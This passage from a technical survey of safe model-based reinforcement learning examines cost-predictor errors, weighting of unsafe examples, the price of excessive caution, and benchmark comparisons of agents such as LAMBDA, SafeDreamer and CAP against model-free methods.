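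Shmueli and Shperberg's own agent, CA-MAMBA, shows how hard it is to check a cost predictor. It controls a team of agents and learns from imagined rollouts. In three simulated robot tasks with a speed limit, the predictor's average error was at most 0.004 per step. That is small compared with the budget of 0.025 per step, but an average can hide missed events. In one task the real cost stayed near zero, so a predictor that always predicted zero would have done about as well. Shmueli and Shperberg say they still need to measure what share of rare costs the predictor detects.

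In a StarCraft battle where each lost unit counted as a cost, the cost predictor's average error was under 1% of the real cost, yet 14-step rollouts underestimated cost by a third. The main cause seems to be that the model predicted states that led to too little future cost. Accurately predicting the cost of harmful states is therefore not enough if the model predicts those states too rarely.

### Weighting and sampling unsafe examples

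The most direct remedy is to make each unsafe example count more in training. If c is the recorded cost, 0 or 1, and q is the predicted probability of a cost, the weighted loss for one step is

−w · c · ln q − (1 − c) · ln(1 − q)

Setting w = 10 multiplies the loss for missing an unsafe step by ten and leaves the loss for safe steps unchanged. LAMBDA uses a binary classifier with a higher weight on unsafe steps, although its table of settings doesn't list the weight. Safe SLAC adopts LAMBDA's binary prediction, but its published loss has no extra weight on unsafe steps.

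Huang and colleagues tested several weights on unsafe steps in SafeDreamer, using the variant that trains its policy in the background. They trained for 1 million steps on PointGoal1 and 2 million on PointGoal2. In both tasks, the weight affected how quickly the policy's cost fell, and a higher weight seemed to help. They suggest that a higher weight offsets the imbalance in the data, and they recommend tuning the weight for each environment. The ablation measured the policy's cost, so it doesn't show whether the predictor became better at recognising hazards.

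The agent can instead draw unsafe examples from memory more often:

1. It keeps a separate list of the stored sequences that contain a cost.
2. It fills a fixed share of every batch from this list.
3. It fills the rest from the whole memory.

Sampling hazardous transitions more often ensures that every batch contains some harm, but it also distorts the transition probabilities the model learns. Suppose 10 of 100 recorded braking manoeuvres ended in a hazard. If the agent samples each hazardous one ten times as often as each of the others, they make up 100 of every 190 draws, and the model predicts a hazard in 53% of braking manoeuvres instead of 10%. Weighting only the cost loss avoids this distortion.

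### How weighting inflates predicted cost

Weighting distorts the predicted cost itself. If a step has a true probability p of a cost, its average weighted loss is

−w · p · ln q − (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the best prediction:

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.025 and w = 10, the predicted cost per step is 0.25/1.225, or about 0.20. An episode of 1,000 such steps has a true expected cost of 25, but the model predicts about 204. The predicted cost falls to 25 only when the true cost is about 2.6, so an agent that constrains the predicted cost to a budget of 25 behaves as if its budget were about 2.6.

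This offers another explanation for SafeDreamer's ablation result. In separate tests on the same two tasks, Huang and colleagues found that a lower budget also brought the cost closer to zero. A higher weight may therefore have helped by effectively tightening the budget rather than by improving the predictor. Comparing the weighted version with an unweighted one on a suitably reduced budget could distinguish between the two explanations.

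The figure of 204 assumes that the model can't tell one step from another. The inflation is smaller when it can:

| How the true cost of 25 arises | Predicted cost with w = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 steps with a 2.5% risk each | 204 |
| 50 steps with a 50% risk each, the rest safe | 45 |
| 25 steps that are certain to be unsafe, the rest safe | 25 |

Weighting is a form of pessimism because it adds to the predicted cost of a step when the model's prediction of whether that step is unsafe is uncertain. But the added margin is uncalibrated, because it depends on w and p, not on how much data the model has. A step that is unsafe at random therefore keeps its margin however often the agent has tried it. A hazard the agent has never met gets no margin, because there are no unsafe examples of it to weight.

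The inflation can make the agent choose the more dangerous of two routes. Suppose a short route has one step with a 50% risk, and a long route has 100 steps with a 0.4% risk each. The long route is safer, with an expected cost of 0.4 against 0.5. But with w = 10, the predicted costs are 3.9 for the long route and 0.9 for the short. Updating the Lagrange multiplier from real costs can correct an overestimate that affects all actions equally, but it can't correct this ranking.

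The correction is simple if the weight is known. Solving the formula for p gives

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

which turns the prediction of 0.20 back into 0.025. For a classifier, this means subtracting ln w from its output before converting the output into a probability. The network still benefits from the larger training signal, because only the final prediction changes.

The formula assumes that the network has reached the best prediction for its weighted loss, so a useful check is to compare the corrected predictions with the costs of recent episodes that the model hasn't trained on. This check also needs unsafe examples, and with 20 recorded costs, random variation alone gives an error of about 22%. After this check, the designer can add a separate margin for epistemic uncertainty.

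### Binary and smoothed costs

A binary classifier suits costs that are either 0 or 1. CA-MAMBA instead uses regression with no bounds on the predicted cost, and some of its imagined costs were slightly negative.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains a model to predict a constant C in states that violate the safety rule and 0 elsewhere. The model predicts this value with a Gaussian distribution, which smooths the prediction by spreading uncertainty about a violation over several consecutive states. For example, if a crash is equally likely to happen in any of five frames, the model can predict C/5 for each, and the predictions still add up to C. A classifier that raised an alarm only above 50% would miss the crash, because the probability in each frame is only 20%.

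*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a "two-hot symlog" distribution to predict costs with DreamerV3. This method compresses a cost x to ln(x + 1) and divides the result between the two nearest points on a fixed scale. The network predicts a probability for every point on the scale, so it can represent a large chance of no cost and a small chance of a high one. SafeDreamer's cost critic learns the same way because costs are too sparse and uneven for direct regression.

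The compression can hide rare harm, however. SafeDreamer's printed formula averages the compressed values and only then reverses the compression. If future cost is 0 with 90% probability and 100 with 10%, the true average is 10, but the formula gives

exp(0.1 × ln 101) − 1 ≈ 0.59

Reversing the compression at each point before averaging would largely remove this error.

### Labels from outside knowledge

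People or other models can also supply information about harm that the cost signal lacks. *OSIL* (2026) learns from recorded trajectories, some labelled "non-preferred", and doesn't need a cost for each step. It trains a cost model to give a non-preferred trajectory a higher total than an unlabelled one. In the standard Bradley–Terry model for such comparisons, totals of 3 and 1 mean an 88% probability that the first trajectory is worse. This probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding the same amount to every step of two equally long trajectories doesn't change it. The totals therefore can't be compared with a budget of 25 without further calibration.

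Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-SAFE*, use a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, to judge recorded driving scenes. The procedure is as follows:

1. The vision-language model receives the front camera image and the car's speed. It returns a safety score from 0, for an imminent crash, to 1, for an empty road.
2. The world model learns to predict this score alongside reward and cost, so the vision-language model isn't needed during policy training or driving.
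3. In states with a low score, the policy learns less strongly from reward.

The simulator calculates the cost from collision risk, distance to other vehicles and lane departures, and the score doesn't replace it. The score scales the reward-based weights of all actions in a state by the same factor, so it doesn't identify which action is dangerous.

The scores were least reliable in the rarest and most dangerous states. They generally fell as the simulator's cost rose, but they could remain high when a collision was imminent or had already happened. Qu and colleagues blame the limits of the vision-language model and the data, which came mostly from expert drivers. The data included few collisions, and many of those were rear-end crashes outside the front camera's view. The researchers therefore capped the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator's cost exceeded 0.9. On the scale in their prompt,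 0.4 describes a yellow light or a car ahead that is braking hard, which seems mild for a collision. The fix also relies on the simulator to detect the danger the vision-language model missed.

Adding the scores to a constrained agent lowered average cost in all six groups of driving tasks, for example from 21.6 to 18.8 on a four-lane road. The driving score rose in four groups and fell in two. But for left and right turns, the agent's cost was no lower than that of DreamerV3, which has no cost constraint.

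### The harm needed to learn about harm

Latyshev and colleagues describe a conflict in safe exploration. To learn an accurate model, the agent must encounter states that may be unsafe, but it can avoid every violation only if it already knows where the hazards are. A cost model that learns only from experience therefore needs some violations to learn from. Safe SLAC, for instance, begins with 60,000 steps of random actions, when it does not yet have a policy for avoiding hazards.

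Learning from recorded data can move this harm to when the data is collected. Recovery RL, which Cao and colleagues compared with FOSP, first learns from offline data that includes violations, then trains in the environment. Those violations still have to happen, in reality or in a simulator, and the data must cover the hazards that the agent will meet.

The alternative is to give the agent the cost function in advance. As and colleagues suggest that an agent with a known mapping from states to costs might learn to satisfy its constraints from imagined experience alone, without violating them in the real environment. It would not have to touch a vase to learn that doing so is harmful. But an agent that observes through a camera would still have to recognise the vase and predict the contact, and both depend on what its world model has learned.

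How much this matters depends on how severe the harm is. A few dozen light contacts with a tyre may be acceptable when training a small race car, but a robot that could fall down a staircase needs an estimate of the cost of falling before it starts.

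## What excessive caution costs in performance

A cost estimate can also be too high. The agent then rejects policies that would have stayed within the budget and ends up with less reward than it could have earned.

### Unused budget

The unused budget is d − C(π), the limit minus the true expected cost of the chosen policy. An agent is over-conservative if it leaves budget unused when a better feasible policy exists.

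Suppose a robot has a cost budget of 25. If it ignored cost, it could earn a reward of 31 at a cost of 60. The best policy within the budget earns 20 at a cost of 25, and a pessimistic agent settles on one that earns 17.9 at a cost of 20. The drop from 31 to 20 comes from the budget itself, and no agent that stays within the budget can avoid it. Only the further drop from 20 to 17.9 comes from excessive caution.

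Unused budget alone does not show that caution reduced reward, because a safer policy sometimes earns just as much. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents a benchmark of six tasks in the video game Doom, which agents play from first-person images. In the easiest version of one task, the agent climbs down a cave and incurs a cost for falling too far. An agent with a fixed penalty on cost left far more of its budget unused than one that adjusted its Lagrange multiplier with Stooke and colleagues' controller, but it earned slightly more reward. The first earned 238 at an average cost of 0.7, and the second earned 232 at a cost of 44.

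For an agent that adds an uncertainty penalty, the unused budget has a simple form. If the chosen policy just meets the penalised constraint, its predicted cost plus its total penalty equals d, and therefore

unused budget = total penalty − (true cost − predicted cost)

If a policy's predicted cost is 18 and its true cost is 20, the model underestimates the cost by 2, so a penalty of 7 is 5 more than necessary.

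### The price of a margin

Let R*(d) be the highest reward that any policy can earn with an expected cost of at most d. If the agent may pick at random between policies at the start of each episode, R* is concave, which means that each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. The slope of R* at d is the optimal Lagrange multiplier λ*. An agent that keeps a margin m acts as if its budget were d − m, so to first order

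lost reward ≈ λ* · m

Suppose R*(d) = 4√d for budgets up to 60, which fits the robot above. At a budget of 25, λ* is 0.4.

| Margin | Budget left | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 9 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 25 | 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The estimate is good for small margins but too low for large ones, because λ* rises as the budget shrinks. When Tomilin and colleagues trained a Lagrangian agent with tighter budgets, its reward fell, and in some tasks the drop was out of proportion to the change in budget.

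A known safe policy gives an upper limit on the price. If it earns R₀ at a cost of C₀ < d, concavity implies

λ* ≤ (R*(d) − R₀) / (d − C₀)

For a robot that can stand still with zero cost and zero reward, the bound is 20/25 = 0.8, twice the true value. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives the bound for several constraints at once as 1/(d − C₀), where d − C₀ is the slack and total reward lies between 0 and 1.

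The largest possible slack is called the Slater constant, ζ. It also determines how much data an agent needs to be both safe and nearly optimal. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves that, in finite state spaces, learning takes about as many samples as it would without a constraint if the final policy may exceed the budget by a small amount ε. If the policy must not exceed the budget at all, learning takes about 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times as many samples.

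This factor comes from λ*, the reward lost per unit of margin. With rewards of at most 1 per step, total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so λ* is at most 1/((1 − γ)ζ). To lose no more than ε in reward, the agent must keep its margin below about ε(1 − γ)ζ. With γ = 0.99, ζ = 10 and ε = 1, the margin must be below about 0.1. The model must then predict cost to within about 0.1 instead of 1, and ten times the precision takes 100 times the data. If ζ is 1, the margin must be below about 0.01, which takes 10,000 times the data. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no algorithm can do much better. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the same reasoning to set a margin of εζ/32 for agents judged by their average reward per step.

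### When the estimate fails

If the margin is larger than the slack, no policy satisfies the pessimistic constraint and λ* has no finite value. CAP's planner then falls back on the action sequences with the lowest penalised cost. In algorithms that use a Lagrange multiplier, the multiplier keeps rising until reward hardly matters. Either way, the agent may learn to stand still, and CAP's agents earned almost no reward with a penalty scale of 10.

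Roboticists call this outcome the freezing robot problem, in which a planner judges every way forward unsafe and the robot stops. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes it partly to an "uncertainty explosion", where cautious predictions for many pedestrians together block every path. But even perfect predictions of each pedestrian's path don't solve the problem if the planner ignores that people make room for a robot, because the excess caution then comes from a missing part of the model rather than from uncertainty. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) points out that performance suffers well before the robot stops. It cites one study in which performance was three times worse at 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots froze only at 0.55.

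The estimate also fails when an agent can't mix policies. Suppose a short route earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 25, and a long one earns 10 at a cost of 5. If the budget is 25, a margin of 2 lowers the limit on expected cost to 23. An agent that can mix meets this limit by taking the short route in 90% of episodes, and loses only 1 unit of reward. An agent that must commit to a single route has to take the long one, and loses 10.

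Finally, an agent may fail to find the best policy that its margin allows. In a HASARD task where the agent collects health items and avoids poison, Tomilin and colleagues observed an agent that took risks at first, then hardly moved, and only later learned to collect items safely. An agent trained only on the hardest level earned a reward of 6.7 there at a cost of 3.9. Another agent, trained for the same number of steps but working up through the easier levels, earned 18.8 at a cost of 4.9. Because of its caution, the first agent earned almost two thirds less reward than the second, although it used only one unit less of its cost budget.

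### Finding the source of the excess

The first check for excessive caution is to lower the penalty scale in a simulator. If reward rises while the true cost stays within the budget, the margin was too large. If reward doesn't rise, the problem is probably exploration or optimisation.

| Source of excess | Test |
|---|---|
| Worst cases added up over steps | Use the highest total over whole rollouts instead and see how far the estimate falls |
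| Noise mistaken for lack of data | Run one network repeatedly from the same state and see whether its totals vary as much as those of different networks |
| Uncertainty counted in both model and critic | Retrain the critics on costs without the penalty and compare their highest estimate with the budget |
| Penalty that grows with the horizon | Lengthen the episode and see whether the margin takes up a larger share of the budget |
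| Uncertainty in states the agent avoids | Track the uncertainty along the policy that would be best without a penalty |

A theoretical margin can grow faster than the budget as episodes get longer. SBSRL's margin is proportional to the square of the episode length. With four state variables, noise of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a sample within 0.000001 of the true dynamics, the margin is 0.2 for 100 steps and 20 for 1,000 steps. If the budget allows 0.025 per step, the margin takes up 8% of the budget at 100 steps and 80% at 1,000.

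SOOPER's penalty has the same problem. It scales with γ/(1 − γ) at each step, and the agent sums it over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the total penalty by 110 if the uncertainty per step stays the same, while a budget with a fixed allowance per step grows only tenfold.

Avoided states are harder to detect because the agent's own data look reassuring. As in the two-corridor example, its uncertainty falls along the policy it runs but not along the one it rejects. This may be why the cautious agent got stuck in the maze of McCarthy and colleagues.

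### Evidence from pessimistic agents

Hogewind and colleagues observed that LAMBDA's final policies stayed below the cost budget, and suggested that a less pessimistic agent could get more reward. Their own agent, Safe SLAC, got more reward than LAMBDA in PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. In PointGoal2 it was slightly behind after 1 million steps, caught up after about 40% more steps, and kept improving as it used more of its cost budget. LAMBDA's reward had levelled off before 1 million steps.

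The comparison between LAMBDA and Safe SLAC doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism. LAMBDA's results came from its original paper and stopped at 1 million steps in PointGoal2, while Safe SLAC trained for 2 million. The two agents also train their critics and policies differently. When As and colleagues replaced LAMBDA's optimistic and pessimistic bounds with averages, reward generally fell. LAMBDA did leave part of its cost budget unused, as Hogewind and colleagues say, but the evidence that this lowered its reward is only suggestive.

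When Wendl and colleagues varied SOOPER's penalty scale, larger scales reduced reward only slightly. SOOPER's design may explain why. If the prior policy has a predicted cost of 12, and the uncertainty along its path adds 3 at a scale of 1, then the total at a scale of 5 is 27. This exceeds the budget of 25, so the prior policy takes over at the first step. The agent still earns the prior policy's reward instead of freezing, and it collects data along the same uncertain path, which lowers the penalty in later episodes. An agent that applies the penalty to its new policy can't lower it this way, because rejecting the policy prevents the agent from collecting the data.

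In a second experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained three prior policies for PointGoal2, each for a different assumed gap between simulator and reality. The more cautious policies earned less reward at first, but SOOPER met the budget from all three starting points and reached what the researchers describe as optimal performance. Starting too cautiously therefore reduced reward only during learning, at least when the agent was able to explore beyond its initial policy.

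Vignola and colleagues argue that uncertainty penalties tighten constraints too much. Such a penalty covers the worst effect of every one-step error, even if no single plausible model would make all those errors together. SBSRL instead checks the policy in each of several complete models. In tests on a pendulum and a cart with a pole, SBSRL used 30 samples, as ActSafe had, and stayed safe with smaller margins than ActSafe required. This supports the argument, but Vignola and colleagues don't report how much reward the smaller margins gained. SBSRL earned more reward than SOOPER in simulation, but this is weaker evidence because the two agents also explore differently.

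Other results from the same paper suggest that moderate pessimism reduces performance only a little. The neural version of SBSRL performed about as well as a less safe version that applied the limit only to the critics' average. Enlarging the ensemble beyond five networks left more unused budget on the cart task and lowered reward slightly. One would expect a small effect because the highest of 20 independent, normally distributed estimates averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.16 for the highest of five.

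How much reward an agent loses by being cautious also depends on where it adds caution. MICE, a method from Gao and colleagues, raises cost estimates near remembered accidents. It met its constraints as well as two methods designed for zero violations did, and it earned more reward than either.

### A fixed weight on cost

HASARD includes a simpler test of caution, in which a model-free agent subtracts w times the cost from its reward. Tomilin and colleagues tried four values of w on the easiest level of every task. The results for collecting health items were as follows:

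| Weight w | Reward as printed | Reward, corrected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 45.5 | 23.1 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

The correction is needed because some printed rewards are implausibly high. An agent that ignored cost earned only 50.8 in this task. In the cave, where reward depends on depth, the printed rewards for the two smallest weights are 610 and 442, while an agent that ignored cost earned 243. The published table probably adds the full cost back to the reward, although the agent had subtracted only w times the cost. Removing the excess gives 242 for both weights in the cave, almost the same as the 243 earned without a penalty.

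After the correction, raising the weight w from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the cost by more than half and the reward by 8%. Raising w to 1 cuts the remaining reward by 60%, and at w = 2 the agent earns no reward. An agent that adjusted its multiplier to the budget earned a reward of 38.2 at a cost of 4.9, which is more than twice the reward with w fixed at 1, and at a lower cost.

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that tuning a fixed weight can produce many trade-offs but can't satisfy a given budget. The example with two routes shows one reason. The short route scores higher at any weight below 0.5 and the long route scores higher at any weight above it, so no fixed weight produces an average cost of 15. An adaptive multiplier can reach that average by alternating between the routes. The study concerns a weight on all cost, and its agents don't estimate epistemic uncertainty, so it offers only indirect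 evidence about a fixed penalty scale.

### When unused budget is worth its price

The multiplier λ* also measures how much reward the agent gains from one more unit of permitted harm. In the earlier example, the last unit of budget adds 0.4 to the reward. If a collision is worse for the operator than losing 0.4 units of reward, it is better to leave that unit unused, and the budget was set too high.

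Operators also need some unused budget to show that a policy is safe. Suppose the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30. The average over 100 test episodes has a standard error of 3, so an operator who wants 95% confidence that the expected cost is below 25 must observe an average below about 20. A policy with a true expected cost of 24 will usually fail this test. Aiming for 20 instead of 25 reduces the reward of the robot in the example by 2.1 units.

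Common ways of scoring benchmarks give no credit for keeping cost further below the budget. For example, Tomilin and colleagues highlight the method with the highest reward among those whose average cost is within the budget. Under that rule, a policy with a reward of 20 and a cost of 24.9 beats one with a reward of 17.9 and a cost of 20, even though the second does less harm.

An average can also make a budget look unused when some episodes go far over it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measured the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes for five model-free algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, and found it was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget of 25. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, but CPO in PointGoal1 had a mean cost of 19. By the definition above, it left 6 units of the budget unused, yet its worst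 10% of episodes had an average cost of 139.

Training with a lower cost budget than the real one sometimes makes agents safer without a collapse in reward. Tetteh and Fleming found this in two tasks where simulated robots run under a speed limit. Lagrangian agents trained this way brought even their worst 10% of episodes within the real budget. Greater caution failed in PointGoal1, where the agent navigates among many hazards. They tried four ways of strengthening the constraint, and reward fell towards zero while the worst 10% of episodes remained over budget, with an average cost above about 130.

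They suggest that caution works where an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Running robots could do this, but in the navigation tasks safe episodes were either rare or earned little reward. None of the agents they tested uses a world model to plan, so it remains unknown whether better predictions of where hazards lie would reduce the performance lost to caution in navigation.

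## Violations and sample efficiency compared with model-free methods

A world model could help a safe agent learn a good policy in fewer real steps, end up with a safer policy, and do less harm while it learns. An agent can have one of these advantages over model-free agents without the others, though papers often present them as a single advantage. An agent that needs a tenth as many steps as another but collides twice as often per step has a fifth as many collisions during training. An agent may also have no collisions because it never learns to move.

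### Fewer steps to a good policy

In 2022, As and colleagues trained LAMBDA from camera images on six Safety Gym tasks, with five seeds each. Training lasted 1 million steps for PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1, and 2 million for the other three tasks. They compared LAMBDA with CPO and with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, two standard model-free algorithms. The table gives each agent's final reward as a multiple of PPO's reward with no cost limit.

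| Task | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | LAMBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.58 | 1.28 |
| PointPush1 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| PointButton1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| DoggoGoal1 | −1.26 | −0.89 | −0.72 | 5.40 |
| Average | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.70 | 1.53 |

The average overstates LAMBDA's lead. In DoggoGoal1, PPO without a cost limit earned only about 1.1, and dividing by that figure gives LAMBDA's reward of 5.9 a normalized score of 5.4. Without this task, LAMBDA averages 0.75, which is below CPO's 0.98 but well above TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.38 and PPO-Lagrangian's 0.17. CPO, however, exceeded the cost budget on every task. LAMBDA's result in DoggoGoal1 is still impressive, since no model-free agent with a cost limit earned a positive reward there.

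The paper is less clear about how many steps LAMBDA saved. According to a caption, the model-free agents trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million in DoggoGoal1, which would be 5 to 50 times as many as LAMBDA. According to the main text, As and colleagues recorded the results of all methods after 1 or 2 million steps. Either way, LAMBDA learned more from its data than the Lagrangian agents on most tasks, but only the caption supports a specific ratio.

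In 2021, Ma and colleagues trained CAP on HalfCheetah for 100,000 steps and obtained a return of 1,456. PPO-Lagrangian needed ten times as many steps, 1 million, to reach 1,437. In Car-Racing, CAP reached 21.7 after 200,000 steps, and FOCOPS, another model-free constrained method, reached 23.4 after 1 million.

Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, also report that their agent, which learns with a world model, matched model-free performance on simulated walking and running tasks with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it satisfied its constraints only about as well as the model-free methods.

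### A safer final policy

LAMBDA was the only agent to finish within the cost budget of 25 on all six tasks, but some of the results were close. Its final cost was 23.1 in CarGoal1 and between 21 and 22 in PointPush1 and PointButton1. As and colleagues measured each cost over ten test episodes per seed, or 50 in all. If the cost of one episode has a standard deviation of 30, the average of 50 has a standard error of 4.2, so a cost of 23.1 is not clearly below 25.

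At the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian met the budget on four of the six tasks, and TRPO-Lagrangian met it on three and barely exceeded it on a fourth. Their main weakness was low reward. In Tomilin and colleagues' Doom tasks, a model-free agent trained on first-person images with Stooke and colleagues' controller consistently met its constraints and usually outperformed the other methods tested. An agent can therefore learn a safe final policy from images without a world model.

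SafeDreamer has the lowest final costs in these comparisons. In 2023, Huang and colleagues trained it from camera images on five tasks for 2 million steps, with five runs per experiment. The variant that trains its policy in the background earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and reduced cost by 94.3%.

That percentage may not refer to total cost. Huang and colleagues normalised their results using the procedure from Ray and colleagues' benchmark, and the version that As and colleagues write out counts only cost above the budget. If Huang and colleagues used the same formula with their budget of 2, a drop in cost from 20 to 3 would count as a 94% reduction, because the excess falls from 18 to 1, while total cost would fall by 85%.

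Huang and colleagues also compared SafeDreamer with DreamerV3, which has a similar world model but ignores cost. In a version of Car-Racing, SafeDreamer reduced cost from 580 to 0.04 per episode and lost less than 2% of the reward. In FormulaOne, where the agent drives around a track using camera images, it reduced cost from 56 to 0.4 but lost 21% of the reward. These results show the effect of adding a cost constraint to a world-model agent, but not how a model-free agent would have done on the same tasks.

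On Safety-Gymnasium, Huang and colleagues tested model-free agents only on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, using sensor readings instead of images. These agents lowered their costs but earned little reward. MBPPO-Lag, which trains a PPO policy with a Lagrange multiplier inside an ensemble of learned world models, had a similar problem, as its reward stopped rising once its cost was fairly low. Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), who developed it, had reported better reward than other constrained model-based methods in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*. Huang and colleagues used the official code but set the cost budget to 2 instead of the usual 25, which may explain part of the difference.

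A low final cost means little if the agent doesn't complete its task. In the overtaking tests run by Li and colleagues, the agent with ORAC's exploration rule crashed about as rarely as COX-Q, but it ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 tests, while COX-Q always finished in time.

### Less harm during training

On average, LAMBDA was no safer per step than the Lagrangian agents. Its cost rate was between 0.034 and 0.046 on the five tasks it learned, above the 0.025 that matches the budget. It was below 0.025 only in PointPush1, where it failed to learn. As a fraction of the cost rate of PPO without a cost limit, LAMBDA averaged 0.47, TRPO-Lagrangian 0.40, PPO-Lagrangian 0.41 and CPO 0.64. LAMBDA had the lowest rate of the four only in PointGoal2.

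The total number of unsafe steps also depends on how long each agent trains. In PointGoal1, LAMBDA's cost rate of 0.034 over 1 million steps amounts to 34,000 unsafe steps. The published figures imply a rate of about 0.029 for TRPO-Lagrangian, but the paper by As and colleagues is inconsistent about how long that agent trained. If it trained for 10 million steps, it had about 285,000 unsafe steps, over eight times as many as LAMBDA. If it trained for only 1 million, it had about 29,000, fewer than LAMBDA.

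CAP caused much less harm than the model-free agents in HalfCheetah, provided that one compares agents of similar skill:

| HalfCheetah agent | Steps | Return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 of 100 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 670 | 98 | 0 of 100 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 1,437 | 151 | 108 of 1,000 |
| FOCOPS | 100,000 | 456 | 85 | 0 of 100 |
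| FOCOPS | 1 million | 1,591 | 160 | 203 of 1,000 |

By the time PPO-Lagrangian had learned to run about as well as CAP, it had broken the speed limit in 108 episodes. Its violation rate per episode was also higher, at 10.8% against 1.7% for CAP. After equal numbers of steps, CAP looks slightly worse on violations than the model-free agents, because after 100,000 steps those agents could not yet run fast enough to break the limit.

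Li and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a simulated humanoid with a speed limit. None of the agents they compared with COX-Q learned to walk fast enough to reach the limit, so their costs were all near zero.

In Car-Racing, where a single skid breaks the limit, CAP had violations in 93 of its 200 episodes. FOCOPS had violations in 172 of its first 200 episodes and 581 of its 1,000. PPO-Lagrangian had 101 violations in 1,000 episodes, all in the first 200, but it then stayed still and ended with a return of −3.2, lower than an agent acting at random. CAP was therefore the safest agent that learned to drive, although it was unsafe in almost half its episodes.

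In the later CERL experiments, LAMBDA and CPO both took about 1.5 million steps to get within budget, which also suggests that a world model doesn't by itself make early training safe.

### Avoiding states from which harm is certain

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) avoids the problem of unequal training lengths by plotting each agent's return against its total violations. Its agent, SMBPO, trains on short rollouts from an ensemble of learned models. Engineers specify in advance which states are unsafe, such as those in which a robot has fallen over.

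Some other states are not yet unsafe but lead to harm whatever the agent does. A car going too fast to stop before a pedestrian is in such a state. Thomas and colleagues call these states irrecoverable, and they assume that harm follows within H steps. In the model, an unsafe state lasts forever and gives a reward of −C at every step. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, an optimal policy avoids both unsafe and irrecoverable states whenever it can, as long as

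C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and H is 10. The formula requires C to be above 0.106. The agent can earn at most 9.6 in discounted reward before the crash, and a penalty of 0.106 at every step after it also has a discounted total of 9.6. Any larger penalty makes the crash worse than staying safe with no reward. If harm could take 100 steps to arrive, C would have to exceed 1.73.

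The formula assumes deterministic dynamics and an accurate model. To allow for model error, Thomas and colleagues prove a version in which the model predicts a set of possible next states and the agent assumes the worst one. In practice, they average over the ensemble because the worst case was too conservative and seemed to harm exploration.

On four simulated robots, with five seeds each, SMBPO earned returns similar to or higher than those of four model-free safe agents, with a fraction of their violations. This is good evidence that SMBPO does less harm during training, but it had an advantage that does not come from its model. It could recognise an unsafe state before ever reaching one, whereas the model-free agents had to learn about danger from violations. A robot that has to identify hazards from camera images would not have this advantage.

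### Unequal inputs, budgets and steps

LAMBDA received only camera images, while the model-free agents it was compared with received readings from a simulated lidar that passes through obstacles. This disadvantage makes LAMBDA's results on most tasks more impressive and explains its failure in PointPush1. A version of LAMBDA with no cost limit also failed there, so caution was not the cause. LAMBDA solved the task safely after As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, so that the goal behind it was visible to the camera.

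SafeDreamer's comparison with LAMBDA has a different weakness. Huang and colleagues ran LAMBDA's official code with a budget of 2 and repeated each action four times, whereas As and colleagues had used a budget of 25 and repeated each action twice. Huang and colleagues also kept the original, very small initial value for the Lagrange multiplier, although As and colleagues recommend retuning it for other safety tasks. The gap might have been smaller if Huang and colleagues had tuned both agents for a budget of 2.

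Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. In Car-Racing, CAP's return was 22 and SafeDreamer's was 763, although both papers used the same game and definition of cost. Better driving could explain part of this gap, but the gap is so large that the two teams may also have scaled the rewards differently.

Steps can also differ in length. For their navigation tasks, Li and colleagues made each simulator step 2.5 times as long and shortened episodes to 400 steps. Each episode therefore covers the same simulated time as 1,000 ordinary steps, and their budget of 10 allows about as much time in hazards as the usual 25. But a million of their steps cover as much simulated time as 2.5 million ordinary ones, so comparing step counts alone makes an agent look more efficient.

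The number of runs also varies. LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and SMBPO were each run five times per task. Ma and colleagues don't state how many runs they used for HalfCheetah and Car-Racing, but they must have averaged several, because their violation counts are fractional. With so few runs, a small difference in cost rate could easily be chance, though differences as large as those between CAP and PPO-Lagrangian are probably real.

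### What the saved steps cost in computation

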